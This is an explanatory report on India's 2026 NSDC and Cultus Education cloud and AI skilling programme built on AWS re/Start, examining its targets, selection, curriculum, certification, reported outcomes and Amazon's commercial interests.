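# India's 2026 cloud and AI training programme with Amazon Web Services

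## What was launched in August 2026, and who runs it

On 23 August 2026 the National Skill Development Corporation (NSDC) and the training company Cultus Education launched a nationwide online programme in cloud computing and artificial intelligence (AI). NSDC is an Indian public-private body that supports vocational training. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, supports the programme with its courses. Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage and software over the internet. The programme has two tiers. The foundational tier offers 150,000 (1.5 lakh) learners basic online lessons on the cloud and AI. The intensive tier offers 10,000 learners instructor-led job training through AWS re/Start, Amazon's free course for unemployed and underemployed people.

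These targets come from a release that India's Ministry of Skill Development and Entrepreneurship (the skill ministry) issued on the day of the launch. TelecomTalk (2026), an Indian technology news site, reported its contents at length. The programme covers every state and Union Territory (an area that the central government administers directly), with a focus on young people in "underserved communities" and in Tier 2 and Tier 3 cities, which are smaller than the largest metropolitan centres, such as Mumbai and Delhi. The tier labels are loose, and press accounts of the release contain no list of cities, no population limit and no share of places reserved for people who live there, so the published terms would allow the programme to fill most of its places in the big cities.

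All the teaching is online. According to the official statement quoted by Outlook Business, this lets learners in smaller cities train without moving to a metropolitan centre. Online-only teaching is a slight departure for re/Start. AWS's general guidance to applicants describes two to three months of "in-person or blended training", though it adds that some partner organisations teach remotely.

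### The four parties

The skill ministry announced the programme and oversees NSDC. None of the accounts of the release mentions a task for the ministry in the training itself. Jayant Chaudhary runs the ministry as Minister of State with independent charge, which means he ranks below cabinet ministers but has none above him in that ministry. He is also a junior minister for education.

NSDC sponsors the programme and chose Cultus as the delivery partner. Auhona Mukherjee's Business Standard report, *Skill ministry, Amazon launch nationwide cloud, AI skilling programme* (2026), describes NSDC as a public-private partnership under the ministry that promotes skill development and supports vocational training. NSDC's chief operating officer, Prashant Sinha, attended the launch. The coverage does not describe how NSDC chose Cultus or whether other companies competed for the work.

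Cultus, the least known of the four, does the daily work. Company-register data in Paperli's *Cultus Education and Technology Services Private Limited* (2025) show a private, unlisted company in Bengaluru, incorporated in August 2022. It was four years old when it took on a target of 150,000 learners. Its paid-up capital, the money shareholders have put in for their shares, was 100,000 rupees, on the order of a thousand US dollars. That is a poor guide to the company's size, since many Indian private companies start with a token sum and fund themselves from revenue or loans. Nalin Kumar Singh became managing director in April 2024, and his title at the launch was *group* managing director, so there may be sister companies. Still, nothing in the register suggests a large institution with a long record.

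AWS provides the lessons for the foundational tier and the re/Start course for the intensive tier. It also awards the AWS Certification, which graduates of the intensive tier are meant to earn by passing an exam. Other organisations usually run re/Start. According to AWS, these "collaborating organizations" manage applications, enrolment and delivery, and then connect graduates with employers. Cultus is one of them, and AWS lists it in its public directory of re/Start partners alongside Indian charities and training firms such as Magic Bus India Foundation, Don Bosco Tech Society and Tech Mahindra Foundation.

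The intensive tier is an existing course, AWS re/Start, taught by one of its listed partners, with NSDC's backing and a large target. The course has been in India for about five years. In Amazon's *AWS re/Start India prepares local talent for cloud careers* (2021), the heads of two training companies, EduBridge and Vinsys, explain why they joined. Girish Singhania of EduBridge wanted to reach "non-tech learners" who had never considered a career in technology. The skill ministry has also worked with the course before. Education21's *MSDE under the SANKALP programme focuses on training 1500 aspirants* describes a 2023 scheme in which learners took re/Start under a joint project of NSDC and a nonprofit partner. The intensive tier's target is more than six times the 1,500 of that scheme.

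### Who answers for the results

Accounts of the launch differ on whose programme this is. The title of the official release, listed by the government's press office (Press Information Bureau, 2026), names NSDC and Cultus as launching the programme "with Support from" AWS and does not mention the ministry. Business Standard's headline credited the ministry and Amazon, but Mukherjee's opening paragraph credited NSDC and Cultus and gave the ministry a supporting role. Rediff ran a report from the news agency PTI under the headline *NSDC And AWS Launch Major Cloud And AI Skilling Initiative* (2026), which omits Cultus. In a report from the agency IANS, published by Prokerala as *Empowering tier 2, tier 3 youth with future skills* (2026), "the government launched" the programme and NSDC acted "under the guidance of" the ministry.

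The official wording deserves the most weight because it matches what each party does. It names the launching bodies as NSDC and Cultus, a young private company that enrols the learners, teaches them and finds them interviews. "Skill ministry and Amazon" suggests instead that the state and one of the world's largest companies are jointly responsible for the outcome. A learner whose class never starts, or who finishes and hears from no employer, would have to complain first to Cultus and then to NSDC, which chose Cultus. AWS is responsible for the quality of its lessons and examinations, and the ministry is indirectly responsible for NSDC.

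This is an interpretation of the published roles. A contract between NSDC and Cultus would show whether it is right, but no account of the launch describes one. The accounts also don't explain what "support" from AWS includes beyond course material. For an earlier collaboration, the ministry's training directorate published a letter from AWS India (2023) on its website, in which the company stated that its offer was independent of any past, current or prospective commercial transaction and that it expected no favourable treatment in return. Reports of the 2026 launch mention no such letter.

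### 150,000 learners or 160,000

The outlets also disagree about how many people the programme is for. Mukherjee gave 150,000 as the number with access to the basic lessons and continued, "Of these, 10,000 participants will undergo AWS re/Start". On that count, the intensive tier is part of the foundational one, and the programme reaches 150,000 people. Others added the two figures to get 160,000. That total is in the headline of the news agency ANI's report, published as Webindia123's *NSDC, Cultus Education partner with AWS to train 1.6 lakh youth* (2026), and in that of Organiser's *Scaling India’s AI Talent Pool* (2026), published three days later.

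TelecomTalk reported the ministry as saying that 150,000 learners will receive foundational training "while" 10,000 participants receive intensive training. This wording leaves unclear whether the 10,000 are included in the 150,000. ANI's reporter used "additionally" instead of "while", which suggests that the 10,000 are extra.

The route through the programme is better evidence that the two figures overlap. Learners register online and start with the basic AWS lessons, and those who show they are ready can move up to re/Start. Anyone who reaches the intensive tier this way has already been a learner in the foundational tier, so adding the two figures counts them twice. ANI's article describes the same order, with learners completing the basic courses "before qualifying for" the instructor-led groups, so its text does not support its headline.

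The simplest reading is that 150,000 people will fill 160,000 course places, with 10,000 of them taking two places each. The total could still be 160,000 people if NSDC intends 150,000 to stop at the basic lessons and another 10,000 to go on, or if Cultus admits some people straight into re/Start, as the course's partner organisations do elsewhere when applicants come to them directly. The release supports neither possibility.

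The gap of 10,000 between the two totals matters less than how easily both obscure the small number of learners who are to be trained for a job. Organiser's headline calls all 160,000 "future tech professionals". Under the lower total of 150,000, only the 10,000 in the intensive tier, or one learner in fifteen, are to receive job training. The other 140,000 are to receive what the ministry calls foundational literacy, and the ministry does not promise them an instructor, certification or interviews. Claims about jobs from this programme therefore apply mainly to the 10,000.

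### What the ministry and its partners want from it

The ministry says three obstacles hold back young people in Tier 2 and Tier 3 cities: limited access to technical training that employers around the world recognise, few connections to technology employers, and a lack of the credentials needed to compete for cloud and AI jobs. The programme is designed to address the first with online courses, the second with introductions to local employers and a closing National Hackathon (a contest in which participants show projects to hiring managers), and the third with the AWS Certification.

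All three obstacles concern what the learners lack. The ministry's account of the problem includes nothing about employers, such as a shortage of entry-level cloud computing jobs in or near these cities. If that shortage exists, even well-trained, certified graduates in small cities would face it. The ministry says the programme will let young people find both training and work without relocating. Online teaching lets them train where they live, but finding work there depends on how many local employers are hiring, or how many distant ones will take on a beginner who works from home. Press accounts of the ministry's release give no figures on vacancies or the three obstacles.

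Chaudhary said the programme reflects a vision in which "access to opportunity is not determined by geography or background". That vision is Viksit Bharat 2047, the government's aim of making India a developed country by the hundredth anniversary of its independence. The minister argued that India needs to equip young people in smaller towns too if it wants to become a global hub for technology and talent, and that programmes like this one will help build an inclusive and skilled workforce. The results of a single course could not confirm or refute these national policy aims.

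Singh, speaking for Cultus, set a standard that is easier to hold the programme to, saying the test of such training is "whether learning translates into confidence, credentials and meaningful career opportunities". Cultus could measure two parts of this by publishing how many learners pass the AWS examination and how many find work that uses what they learned. Singh also promised an "outcome-led journey" from learning to employer connections, but gave no figure for any outcome. Rani Burchmore, who leads AWS's work on skills and social impact in the Asia-Pacific region, spoke of bringing "net-new" talent into the workforce, meaning people who would not otherwise have entered it. This is the hardest of the three claims to support, because it would require evidence of what the same people would have done without the course.

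### What the announcement leaves out

TelecomTalk's account of the release covers the programme from registration to the hackathon and includes statements from all the main speakers. It gives no budget, no start date for the first re/Start groups and no date by which the programme should have reached its 150,000 learners. It says 10,000 people will "receive" intensive training, but gives no target for how many should finish it or pass the examination. There is no target for jobs either; graduates get "access to qualified interview opportunities". The account also mentions no duty on NSDC, Cultus or AWS to publish results. The agency reports and Business Standard's article do not supply any of this missing information.

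The most puzzling question is who pays. AWS describes re/Start as "free to the learner", so the money for instructors, mentors and examinations for 10,000 people could come from the ministry, NSDC, Amazon, Cultus or an outside donor. A fee for each person enrolled would give Cultus a reason to enrol widely, while a fee paid only when a graduate starts work would give it a reason to choose learners carefully and keep supporting them. Without the payment terms, outsiders cannot tell which of these situations Cultus is in.

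Other NSDC partnerships have disclosed more. The 2023 re/Start scheme was part of a project called AMBER. Education21 names AMBER's funders as the ministry (through its SANKALP skills programme) and private philanthropy, and gives a target of 30,000 young people, half of them women. Oracle (2025) announced Project Vidya, a training programme with NSDC, with a target of up to 500,000 young people and women by 2028. Neither announcement gives full accounts, but observers can check in 2028 whether Oracle reached its figure. The 2026 programme has no equivalent deadline.

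There has been little news of the programme's progress. The Press Information Bureau lists fifteen further releases from the ministry between the launch and 9 October 2026. Six of them are about WorldSkills, an international competition for young tradespeople, and none has the cloud and AI programme in its title. The ministry may have mentioned the programme in a release on another subject, and Cultus may have enrolled many people without announcing it. Job results could not have been available by then, because the list ends less than seven weeks after the launch and re/Start normally takes two to three months. Enrolment figures could have been, but neither the launch coverage nor the list of releases includes any. Without results from the programme itself, evidence on whether this kind of training leads to work has to come from comparable programmes, starting with re/Start and Amazon's online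 lessons in other places where they have run for years.

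## How the training works, from registration to job interview

NSDC and Cultus have only outlined how learners move through the programme. Other organisations that teach re/Start, in India and abroad, have published far more about how they select and teach people. Their courses are the best guide to the steps NSDC and Cultus have not described, though Cultus may do things differently.

Consider a commerce graduate in Salem, a mid-sized city in Tamil Nadu, who has been looking for work since she left college.

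### Registration and the basic lessons

Participants register online and then work through AWS's digital lessons on the cloud and AI. TelecomTalk's account of the ministry's release mentions no age limit or entry qualification for this stage, and it does not name the lessons. They probably come from AWS Skill Builder, Amazon's online learning site, which has more than 900 cloud and AI courses. Without a list of the lessons, outsiders cannot tell whether this foundational tier takes an afternoon or several weeks.

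It is also unclear who counts towards the target of 150,000 learners. Business Standard reported that they "will receive access" to the material. Under that wording, NSDC could reach its target by issuing 150,000 logins, even if many people stopped after the first lesson, as often happens with free online courses.

The ministry has worked with Amazon on basic lessons before. CXOToday's *DGT collaborates with AWS India to offer skilling programs on emerging technologies* describes a scheme for students at government-supervised vocational institutes, which covered cloud computing, AI and data annotation (labelling the examples that AI systems learn from). Unlike those students, who already belonged to an institute, the graduate in Salem would be studying alone, and NSDC and Cultus have not said whom she can ask for help before she reaches the intensive tier.

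### Getting one of the 10,000 places

None of the launch coverage explains how learners demonstrate the "readiness" they need for re/Start, who judges it, or how Cultus will choose if more than 10,000 people qualify.

AWS generally requires learners to be at least 18, unemployed or underemployed, free to attend the sessions and able to take a new job afterwards. They need no background in technology. Conditions vary by country and partner organisation, and some Indian partners are much stricter.

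Applicants to Tata STRIVE's *AWS re/Start Program*, which a Tata charitable trust runs, need a degree in computing or another technical or scientific subject. They take a multiple-choice test of mathematics, logical reasoning and English, then an online interview covering communication skills, motivation and willingness to learn. Magic Bus India Foundation's *AWS re/Start programme* also has an intake test and a rule about science and technology degrees. It takes people aged 21 to 25 who live in one of six large cities and whose families earn less than 300,000 rupees (3 lakh) a year.

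Tata STRIVE would reject the commerce graduate because of her degree, and Magic Bus would reject her because of her address, even if she had done well in the basic lessons. SMART Academy's *Amazon Web Services (AWS) re/Start program on cloud computing* lists only a degree and a minimum age of 21 as conditions. The academy charges a deposit of 3,000 rupees and refunds it to learners who finish. The deposit gives learners a reason to stay, but it could also keep out people who have no savings.

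If Cultus copies the degree rule, the programme will exclude everyone who left education after school, including many people in the "underserved communities" the ministry wants to reach. Without the rule, Cultus will be teaching programming and networking to people with less preparation than most Indian re/Start learners. The choice will also affect any job figures. People who pass a hard test and an interview are more likely to find work even without the course, so strict selection makes a course look more effective than it is.

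If Cultus interviewed two candidates for each of the 10,000 places, at 20 minutes each, the interviews alone would take more than 6,600 hours. An automatic quiz at the end of the basic lessons would take far less time, but it would be a much weaker test of whether someone can keep up with a full-time course.

### What re/Start teaches

Most of the subjects are about keeping rented computers running. Linux is the operating system on many cloud servers, and learners control it by typing commands. Beginners can use the programming language Python to write scripts, short programs that automate repetitive tasks. Networking covers how computers find one another and exchange data. The security lessons cover who may use a system and which traffic to let in. A relational database keeps information in linked tables, such as one for customers and another for their orders.

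Automation means having software do routine work, such as making a backup every night. The core AWS services are the ones customers rent most: servers, storage, databases and the connections between them. Learners practise using them in "labs", which are exercises on working cloud systems. They also get coaching on CVs and interviews.

AI is a small part of this training. According to the ministry's release, the training will include "AI fundamentals". In Per Scholas' *AWS re/Start Training*, an online version from an American nonprofit, the AI part is an introduction to the AI services AWS sells. The main skills AWS lists for re/Start do not include AI. Although the launch publicity gave cloud and AI equal prominence, the intensive tier is mainly a course in running cloud systems.

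### An example: a website that has lost its database

Suppose an online shop breaks down one morning. Customers can open the home page but get an error when they look up their orders. The shop rents a web server from Amazon's EC2 service and a database from its RDS service. A junior support worker might deal with the fault like this:

1. She logs in to the web server, which runs Linux, and reads the latest entries in its error log. They show that attempts to reach the database "timed out". A wrong password would have brought a quick rejection. Silence suggests that the database is down or that something is blocking the messages on the way.
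2. She opens CloudWatch, the AWS monitoring service. The database is running and has plenty of free space, but its number of connections fell to zero at 9.10.
3. She checks the database's security group, a set of rules about which traffic may reach it. The rule that let the web server in has gone. In CloudTrail, which records changes to an AWS account, she finds that a colleague deleted it at 9.08.
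4. She restores the rule for the web server only. Opening the database to the whole internet would also bring the shop back, but then anyone could try to break in.
5. She runs a short query on the database to check that the latest orders are there, and then tests the website.
6. She writes a Python script that tries the connection every minute and sends an alert if it fails.

The task uses nearly every subject in the course. If the database itself were damaged, however, a beginner should pass the problem and her findings to a senior engineer. Amazon's description of re/Start in Britain includes training in this step, called "escalation".

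The partner organisations describe their graduates' work at about this level. Tata STRIVE mentions "initial troubleshooting", and Magic Bus India Foundation lists IT technicians and first-line support staff. AWS goes further and includes jobs "up to infrastructure engineer". The partners' descriptions are more believable for a course of about three months. Amazon's own paid course, the AWS Cloud Institute, which AWS closed in June 2026, took nine months of full-time study.

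AI tools can now also analyse errors and suggest fixes, and AWS (2026) announced that the new version of its developer exam, due on 1 December 2026, would cover them. A beginner using such a tool might get through the first three steps in a minute, but she would still need to know why the fourth step calls for a narrow rule, because a bad suggestion there could expose every customer's data.

### Full-time study, usually in small groups

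In Britain, Amazon describes the usual re/Start course as a full-time, classroom-based course that lasts 12 weeks, with 25 learners in each group. Other versions are also full-time but differ in many other ways.

| Course | Teaching | Length | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Britain) | Classroom | 12 weeks | Full-time |
| Tata STRIVE (India) | Classroom or online | 12 weeks | Monday to Saturday, 9 to 5.30 |
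| Magic Bus India Foundation | Classroom | 12 weeks | Monday to Friday, 6 to 8 hours a day |
| SMART Academy (India) | Classroom | 12 weeks | Full-time |
| Per Scholas (United States) | Online, live instructor | 15 weeks | Monday to Friday, 9 to 4 |
| Cultus (India, 2026) | Online, with instructors | Not announced | Not announced |

Including breaks, these timetables add up to 612 hours at Tata STRIVE, 525 at Per Scholas and between 360 and 480 at Magic Bus. Cultus could therefore run a much shorter or longer course than another partner and still call it re/Start. AWS and the nonprofit Generation India have already offered a full-time online version in India, but not to this many learners.

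Full-time study limits what students can earn, even when the course is free. Tata STRIVE does not admit people who regularly work more than 16 hours a week, and Per Scholas has no evening or weekend classes. The launch coverage mentions no living allowance, so if Cultus keeps the usual timetable, the graduate in Salem would have to go without most of a wage for about three months. Evening classes would let her keep a job, but the course would take much longer.

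### What 10,000 learners would require

Cultus has not announced a group size. With the usual 25 learners per group, 10,000 learners would form 400 groups, compared with 60 for the 1,500 learners in the 2023 scheme that Education21 described.

The number of instructors depends on how quickly Cultus wants to train everyone. Four 12-week rounds fit into a year, so finishing within a year would mean running 100 groups at once, with at least 100 instructors if each teaches one group at a time. Over two years, 50 would be enough. These figures exclude mentors, interview coaches and replacements for instructors who leave. They are also based on a target of 10,000 people starting the course. If NSDC wants 10,000 to finish it, Cultus will have to enrol more.

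Amazon wants re/Start instructors to hold AWS certifications and know its systems in depth. People with those skills can also work as cloud engineers, so Cultus would be competing with technology companies for them. It would need only a quarter as many instructors if it taught groups of 100 instead of 25. Lectures would work about as well at that size, but labs would not, because learners get stuck in different places and need someone to look at what they have typed. Amazon can easily supply the computers for the labs, so any shortage is more likely to be of people who can help.

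Learners also need equipment. Per Scholas requires a laptop or desktop computer with 8 gigabytes of memory and an internet connection of at least 20 megabits per second. Tata STRIVE asks for a computer and a steady connection. A phone is enough for watching the basic lessons, but it is poorly suited to typing Linux commands all day. Magic Bus takes learners from families with incomes below 25,000 rupees a month, which leaves little for a laptop, but it teaches at its own centres, so they do not have to study at home. People can join the 2026 programme without moving to a big city, but they will have to find a computer, a reliable connection and a quiet room themselves unless Cultus lends equipment or opens local study centres, neither of which the launch coverage mentions.

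Language could also be an obstacle in smaller cities. AWS offers its basic cloud examination in English and about a dozen other languages and variants, none of them Indian. A separate government course in basic AI, YUVA AI for All, is available in 11 Indian languages, including Hindi and Tamil, according to the Press Information Bureau. Cultus has not said which languages it will teach in. If it hired instructors who explain networking in Tamil, the graduate in Salem might learn faster, but she would still have to sit the examination in English.

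### What the certification tests

The release does not identify the promised "AWS Certification". AWS re/Start normally prepares people for the AWS Certified Cloud Practitioner exam, one of two that AWS classes as foundational. The other, AI Practitioner, has the same length and price. Cultus could choose AI Practitioner because the programme has AI in its title, but Cloud Practitioner is more likely because all the Indian re/Start partners that describe their certification in detail use it.

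According to AWS, candidates have 90 minutes to answer 65 questions, either at a test centre or online under supervision. The examination costs 100 US dollars, and a pass is valid for three years. One attempt for each of 10,000 learners would cost 1 million dollars, though Amazon sets the fee and can waive it.

All the questions are multiple choice, some with more than one right answer. According to AWS's exam guide, only 50 count towards the score. The other 15 are trial questions for future exams, and candidates cannot tell which they are. The pass mark is 700 on a scale from 100 to 1,000. AWS adjusts the scores to allow for easier and harder versions of the exam, so 700 does not mean 70% of answers correct. Candidates do not have to pass each topic separately, and AWS does not penalise wrong guesses.

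Technology and services make up 34% of the marks, security 30%, general cloud concepts 24%, and billing and customer support 12%. A typical question might be which service records changes to an account. Candidates who remember the answer, CloudTrail, get the mark even if they have never used it to find a fault.

AWS's exam guide excludes coding, troubleshooting, implementation and the design of cloud systems. Restoring the shop's website was mostly troubleshooting and implementation, and the Python script was coding. The certificate therefore shows an employer that the applicant knows the vocabulary and the main products, including how Amazon charges for them. AWS also recommends it to people in sales and marketing. Its certifications for specific technical jobs start one level higher.

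A re/Start graduate may well be able to do more than this examination tests, since she has spent weeks in the labs, but the certificate does not show these extra skills. To convince an employer that she has them, she would need a practical test, a project or a reference from her instructor.

### "Will earn" a certification

TelecomTalk reported from the release that graduates "will earn" an AWS Certification, and Business Standard wrote that those who complete the programme "will receive" one. AWS promises less on its re/Start page, where it says learners can "prepare for" the examinations and take practice and full versions for free. Certification depends on passing, which nobody can guarantee in advance.

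Magic Bus India Foundation distinguishes the re/Start completion certificate from an AWS Certification. Learners who finish its final assessment get the completion certificate and a voucher for the AWS examination, which they may pass or fail. The similar names could mislead an employer, because a graduate could have "AWS re/Start" on a certificate without holding an AWS Certification.

The promise could still be true if NSDC counts only those who pass as graduates. As a hypothetical example, suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 learners finish the course and 6,000 pass. By Magic Bus's method there would be 8,000 graduates, three-quarters of them certified, but if only those who pass count, there would be 6,000, all certified. Reporting separately how many finish and how many pass would prevent the confusion. NSDC should also say who pays for retakes, which the launch coverage does not mention.

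### Interviews and the hackathon

The ministry has not explained what it means by "qualified" interview opportunities with "local" employers, named any employers, or said how many interviews each graduate can expect. "Local" could mean employers in Salem, or in Chennai, more than 300 kilometres away. When re/Start came to India in 2021, Amazon named Capgemini, a technology company that then had about 150,000 staff in the country, as an employer. Capgemini helped to pay for the course and planned to interview and hire selected graduates. A similar commitment would make the 2026 promise much firmer.

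Building links with local employers is harder from a distance, and Cultus has 28 states and eight Union Territories to cover. Per Scholas asks people on most of its remote courses to live within reach of one of its campuses, partly so that it can help them find work. Its national re/Start course is an exception, but Per Scholas warns applicants that remote jobs for beginners are "difficult to obtain" and that they should be ready to work on an employer's premises.

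NSDC and Cultus have not announced a date, place or entry rules for the closing National Hackathon, or said whether people from the foundational tier can take part. If all 10,000 re/Start learners entered in teams of four, there would be 2,500 projects, and watching each for five minutes would take more than 200 hours. Earlier rounds would therefore have to eliminate most teams before any hiring manager saw their work. Because groups finish months apart, a learner from an early one might also wait most of a year for the hackathon, when she needs to meet employers in the weeks after her course.

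## What Amazon reports about its training, and what it gains

Amazon's main result for re/Start is that more than 30,000 people have secured technology jobs after the course since 2017, according to an article it updated on 28 September 2026. Re/Start runs in more than 270 cities in 70 countries. The partner organisations that teach the course supply the job figures, and Amazon does not explain how they collect the figures or whether anyone checks them.

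### What a count of jobs can show

The count is reasonable evidence that re/Start can lead to work, but a poor guide to any one learner's chances, because Amazon does not say how many people started. The share who found technology jobs would be three in four if 40,000 people had enrolled, but one in five if 150,000 had. Amazon also does not define "technology jobs", so the total could include both permanent engineering posts and short help-desk contracts.

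Some of the 30,000 would have found such jobs anyway. The article's main example is Olumuyiwa Kolayemi, who took re/Start in the United States after moving there from Nigeria. He had a master's degree in engineering and had once taken a short computing course. Amazon's *Upskilling program AWS re/Start doubles its global presence* (2021) describes a graduate who already had a first-class degree in creative computing. Both had struggled to find suitable work before the course, so they may well have needed it to get their jobs, but people with their education might also have found such work another way.

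To measure that, researchers would need to follow similar people who did not take the course. Amazon's published results for re/Start don't include such a comparison, but independent researchers have run trials of Per Scholas, the nonprofit that taught Kolayemi.

Amazon's worldwide total of 30,000 counts people who have already found jobs, while the 10,000 places in India are for trainees, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Amazon's count rose by 10,000 between June 2025 and September 2026, which means that partners in 70 countries took almost 16 months to add as many hires as the Indian programme has places. If only half of the Indian learners found technology jobs, the programme would produce 5,000 hires, half of what re/Start added worldwide in that time.

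### Interviews for 90% or 98% of graduates

Amazon's older claims are about job interviews. Amazon (2021) wrote that the course connected "more than 90%" of graduates with interviews. Amazon's *AWS re/Start launches in three new cities across the U.S* says "up to 90%", which is a maximum rather than a minimum. By October 2022, the figure was "over 98%", according to a graphic for Amazon's *5 ways AWS re/Start training prepares people for careers in cloud computing* (2022).

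The company made a similar claim about India the following May. According to Amazon's *AWS’s long-term commitment in India to reach 1,36,500 crores* (2023), re/Start had connected over 98% of its Indian graduates with "employment opportunities" at organisations including Accenture, Capgemini, Cognizant and Unilever. AWS's current re/Start page has no percentage of either kind.

A graduate "connected with job interview opportunities" may not have had an interview, let alone got a job. A partner organisation might count a graduate as connected once it has sent her CV to an employer or invited her to an online job fair. The phrase "employment opportunities" is even vaguer. Without definitions, nobody can tell whether the rise from 90% to 98% came from better links with employers or a looser way of counting.

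The percentages also exclude people who dropped out. Suppose 25 people start a course and 20 finish. The partner sends all 20 CVs to employers, who interview 12 people and hire eight. Amazon could truthfully report that it connected 100% of graduates with opportunities, even though 40% of graduates and 32% of those who started found work.

The 2026 programme promises interview opportunities, in wording close to Amazon's, so NSDC and Cultus could keep that promise even if employers hired no graduates.

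### Earlier AWS training in India

Amazon brought Re/Start to India in October 2021. It planned groups in Bengaluru, Chennai, Kolkata, Mumbai, Pune and Thiruvananthapuram, with instructors from five training companies teaching online. The announcement set no target for the number of learners. The closest Amazon came to reporting a result was its 98% claim of May 2023, but it did not say how many graduates that covered, which could be a few hundred or several thousand.

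The best-documented scheme is the one for 1,500 learners. *MSDE, under the SANKALP Programme, to train 1500 aspirants in cloud skills* (Parul, 2023) reported it in August 2023. The scheme was part of Project AMBER, in which NSDC and the nonprofit Generation India trained people for many kinds of work, from nursing assistance to sales. AMBER has published more results than most Indian training schemes, but these combine all its courses.

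Generation India's *Project AMBER Report* (2024) puts the number of people trained by July 2024 at about 26,000 and the placement rate within three months of graduation at 73%. Nine months later the World Bank (2025), which helped to fund the project, reported a verified placement rate of 65% among nearly 24,000 certified learners. Stricter checking may explain some of the fall. The World Bank expected the rate to rise because recent graduates were still looking for work.

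Neither figure is very informative about the cloud learners. If all 1,500 places were filled, cloud learners would make up 5% of AMBER's planned 30,000 trainees, so the project's overall placement rate would be only five percentage points higher if all of them found jobs than if none did. In *Project AMBER*, Vinsys, one of the five companies that launched re/Start in India, reports more than 1,100 AMBER graduates and more than 800 placed, but it does not give separate results for the cloud course.

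Generation India's *India Impact Report* (2026), a later summary of all its work, is no more help. It reports that 77% of learners were in work within three months, but only 9% of its learners trained for technology jobs, while 58% trained for customer service and sales.

Individual stories suggest that the cloud course can lead to well-paid jobs. The 2024 AMBER report features two re/Start graduates, one earning 870,000 rupees a year at the software company UKG and the other 1.1 million at New Relic. A customer-care graduate in the same report earned 240,000. But Generation India chose these examples for a publicity document, which gives no average salary for re/Start graduates.

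#### A question in parliament

In August 2024 an MP, Daggumalla Prasada Rao, asked the Ministry of Skill Development and Entrepreneurship how many women in Andhra Pradesh had trained in cloud skills under AMBER, and how many trainees had found jobs. The ministry's reply, *SANKALP Program* (2024), lists 67 women trained as "Cloud Application Developers", 22 in Guntur district and 45 in Visakhapatnam. It reports job placements only as a total for all AMBER courses in the state, with 573 people placed out of 1,108 trained, or 52%.

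AMBER's placement rate was lower in Guntur and Visakhapatnam, the two districts where the women had trained. It had placed 103 of 437 trainees there, or 24%, compared with 70% in the other three districts. This does not prove that the cloud course did badly, since most of the 437 may have taken other courses and some may have only just finished. The ministry could count cloud trainees by sex and district, and placements by district, so it probably had the records to work out how many of the 67 women had found jobs, which was close to what the MP had asked.

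#### An evaluation of AMBER

AMBER also has a comparison group, which Amazon's figures lack. The research firm Mathematica compared AMBER trainees with people on public training courses for the same or similar jobs. According to Generation India's report of the findings, 66% of AMBER trainees found work within 90 days of graduating, against 21% of the comparison group. About 15 months after certification, 44% of AMBER trainees were still employed, against 25% of the comparison group.

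The 19-point gap at 15 months is encouraging, and Mathematica was reasonably confident that Generation's methods had caused it. However, the comparison is with other training, so it does not show what would have happened without any training. It probably does not cover the cloud scheme either, because *Generation Evaluation in India and Kenya* (Borkum, Berends and colleagues, 2022) examined four programmes for the first phase and is dated June 2022, more than a year before the announcement of the 1,500 places.

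The methods Mathematica was testing also included much more than lessons. Generation India lined up about three jobs for every two learners before a group started, and 40% to 45% of the payment to training companies depended on learners getting jobs and staying in them. Neither practice appears in the launch coverage of the 2026 programme. If NSDC wants results like AMBER's, copying these practices would be safer than relying on the AWS course alone.

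#### Online lessons for vocational students

Under its agreement with the ministry's Directorate General of Training, also from August 2023, AWS offered free self-paced courses on the directorate's website, Bharat Skills, and planned to train teachers as well. CXOToday and Daily Excelsior's *Skill development ministry partners with AWS India to upskill students* both mention some 15,000 vocational institutes, but this is how many the directorate covers, not how many used the courses. Neither report gives a target for students, and there appear to be no published figures on how many finished a course or found work.

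Amazon reports that, across all its cloud training in India, it had trained more than 4 million people by May 2023 and more than 10 million by June 2026. That is an increase of about 6 million in 37 months, or roughly 160,000 a month. The foundational tier's target of 150,000 learners is therefore about one month's average increase. Amazon does not explain how much of a course someone must complete to count as trained, and it gives no employment figure for the 10 million.

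### What Amazon gains

In May 2023 Amazon announced that it would spend 12.7 billion US dollars on cloud infrastructure in India by 2030, on top of the 3.7 billion it had invested between 2016 and 2022. In June 2026, two months before the training programme launched, it added 13 billion for AI and the cloud. The headline figure of 48 billion dollars that month also includes Amazon's shopping and delivery businesses. Outlook Business' *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy Meets PM Modi* puts the AI and cloud part at more than 21 billion by 2030.

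AWS earns money from a data centre only when customers rent its machines, and customers need staff who can run what they rent. When re/Start came to India, Amit Mehta, who led AWS's training business there, said that demand for the cloud was "far outpacing" the supply of skilled workers and that organisations were struggling to hire. AWS loses business when a company puts off moving to the cloud because it cannot find staff. Whoever pays for it, teaching 10,000 beginners costs little compared with billions of dollars of buildings and equipment.

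Amazon's re/Start course is meant both to help unemployed people and to supply staff to companies that pay AWS, and Amazon has been open about the second purpose. In 2021 it said the original goal was to "help our AWS customers and partners identify skilled entry-level cloud talent". Kevin Kelly, an AWS director, told the company's business partners the same thing in *AWS re/Start Creates New Career Paths in Cloud Computing*, where he wrote of building "a pipeline for entry-level cloud roles".

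The Indian government is also a customer. Amazon's 2023 investment announcement lists the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology among the organisations that use AWS. It also quotes Rajeev Chandrasekhar welcoming the investment. He was then a junior minister in both that ministry and the skill ministry, which promoted AWS's courses. This overlap is a reason to publish the terms of training agreements, though there is no evidence that free courses influenced any purchase. AWS denied any such link in its letter about its work with the training directorate.

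### Do learners gain too?

A shortage of cloud workers is good for people who want cloud jobs. Rob Greenwood of Steamhaus, a British firm that advises companies on AWS, said in 2021 that skilled engineers were "incredibly difficult" to find and that re/Start had been an invaluable source of recruits. A learner who has practised on AWS systems is more useful to such a firm than one who has only studied the theory, and the training is free for the learner.

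But Amazon's interests only partly match the learner's. Amazon benefits when its customers have plenty of applicants to choose from, even if many of those applicants never get a job, whereas the commerce graduate in Salem benefits only if somebody hires her. If 50 people trained for every 20 vacancies, AWS's customers could fill their posts quickly and perhaps more cheaply, but 30 of those trained would not get a job.

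Promoting one company's courses also raises a concern about competition. A ministry that does so helps to produce workers who know that company's products, which gives employers a reason to buy those products. *Cloud Infrastructure Services* (2025), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), records a small cloud provider's complaint that the largest companies' training and certifications influence students' preferences from an early stage. The provider competes with those companies, so it had an interest in making this argument.

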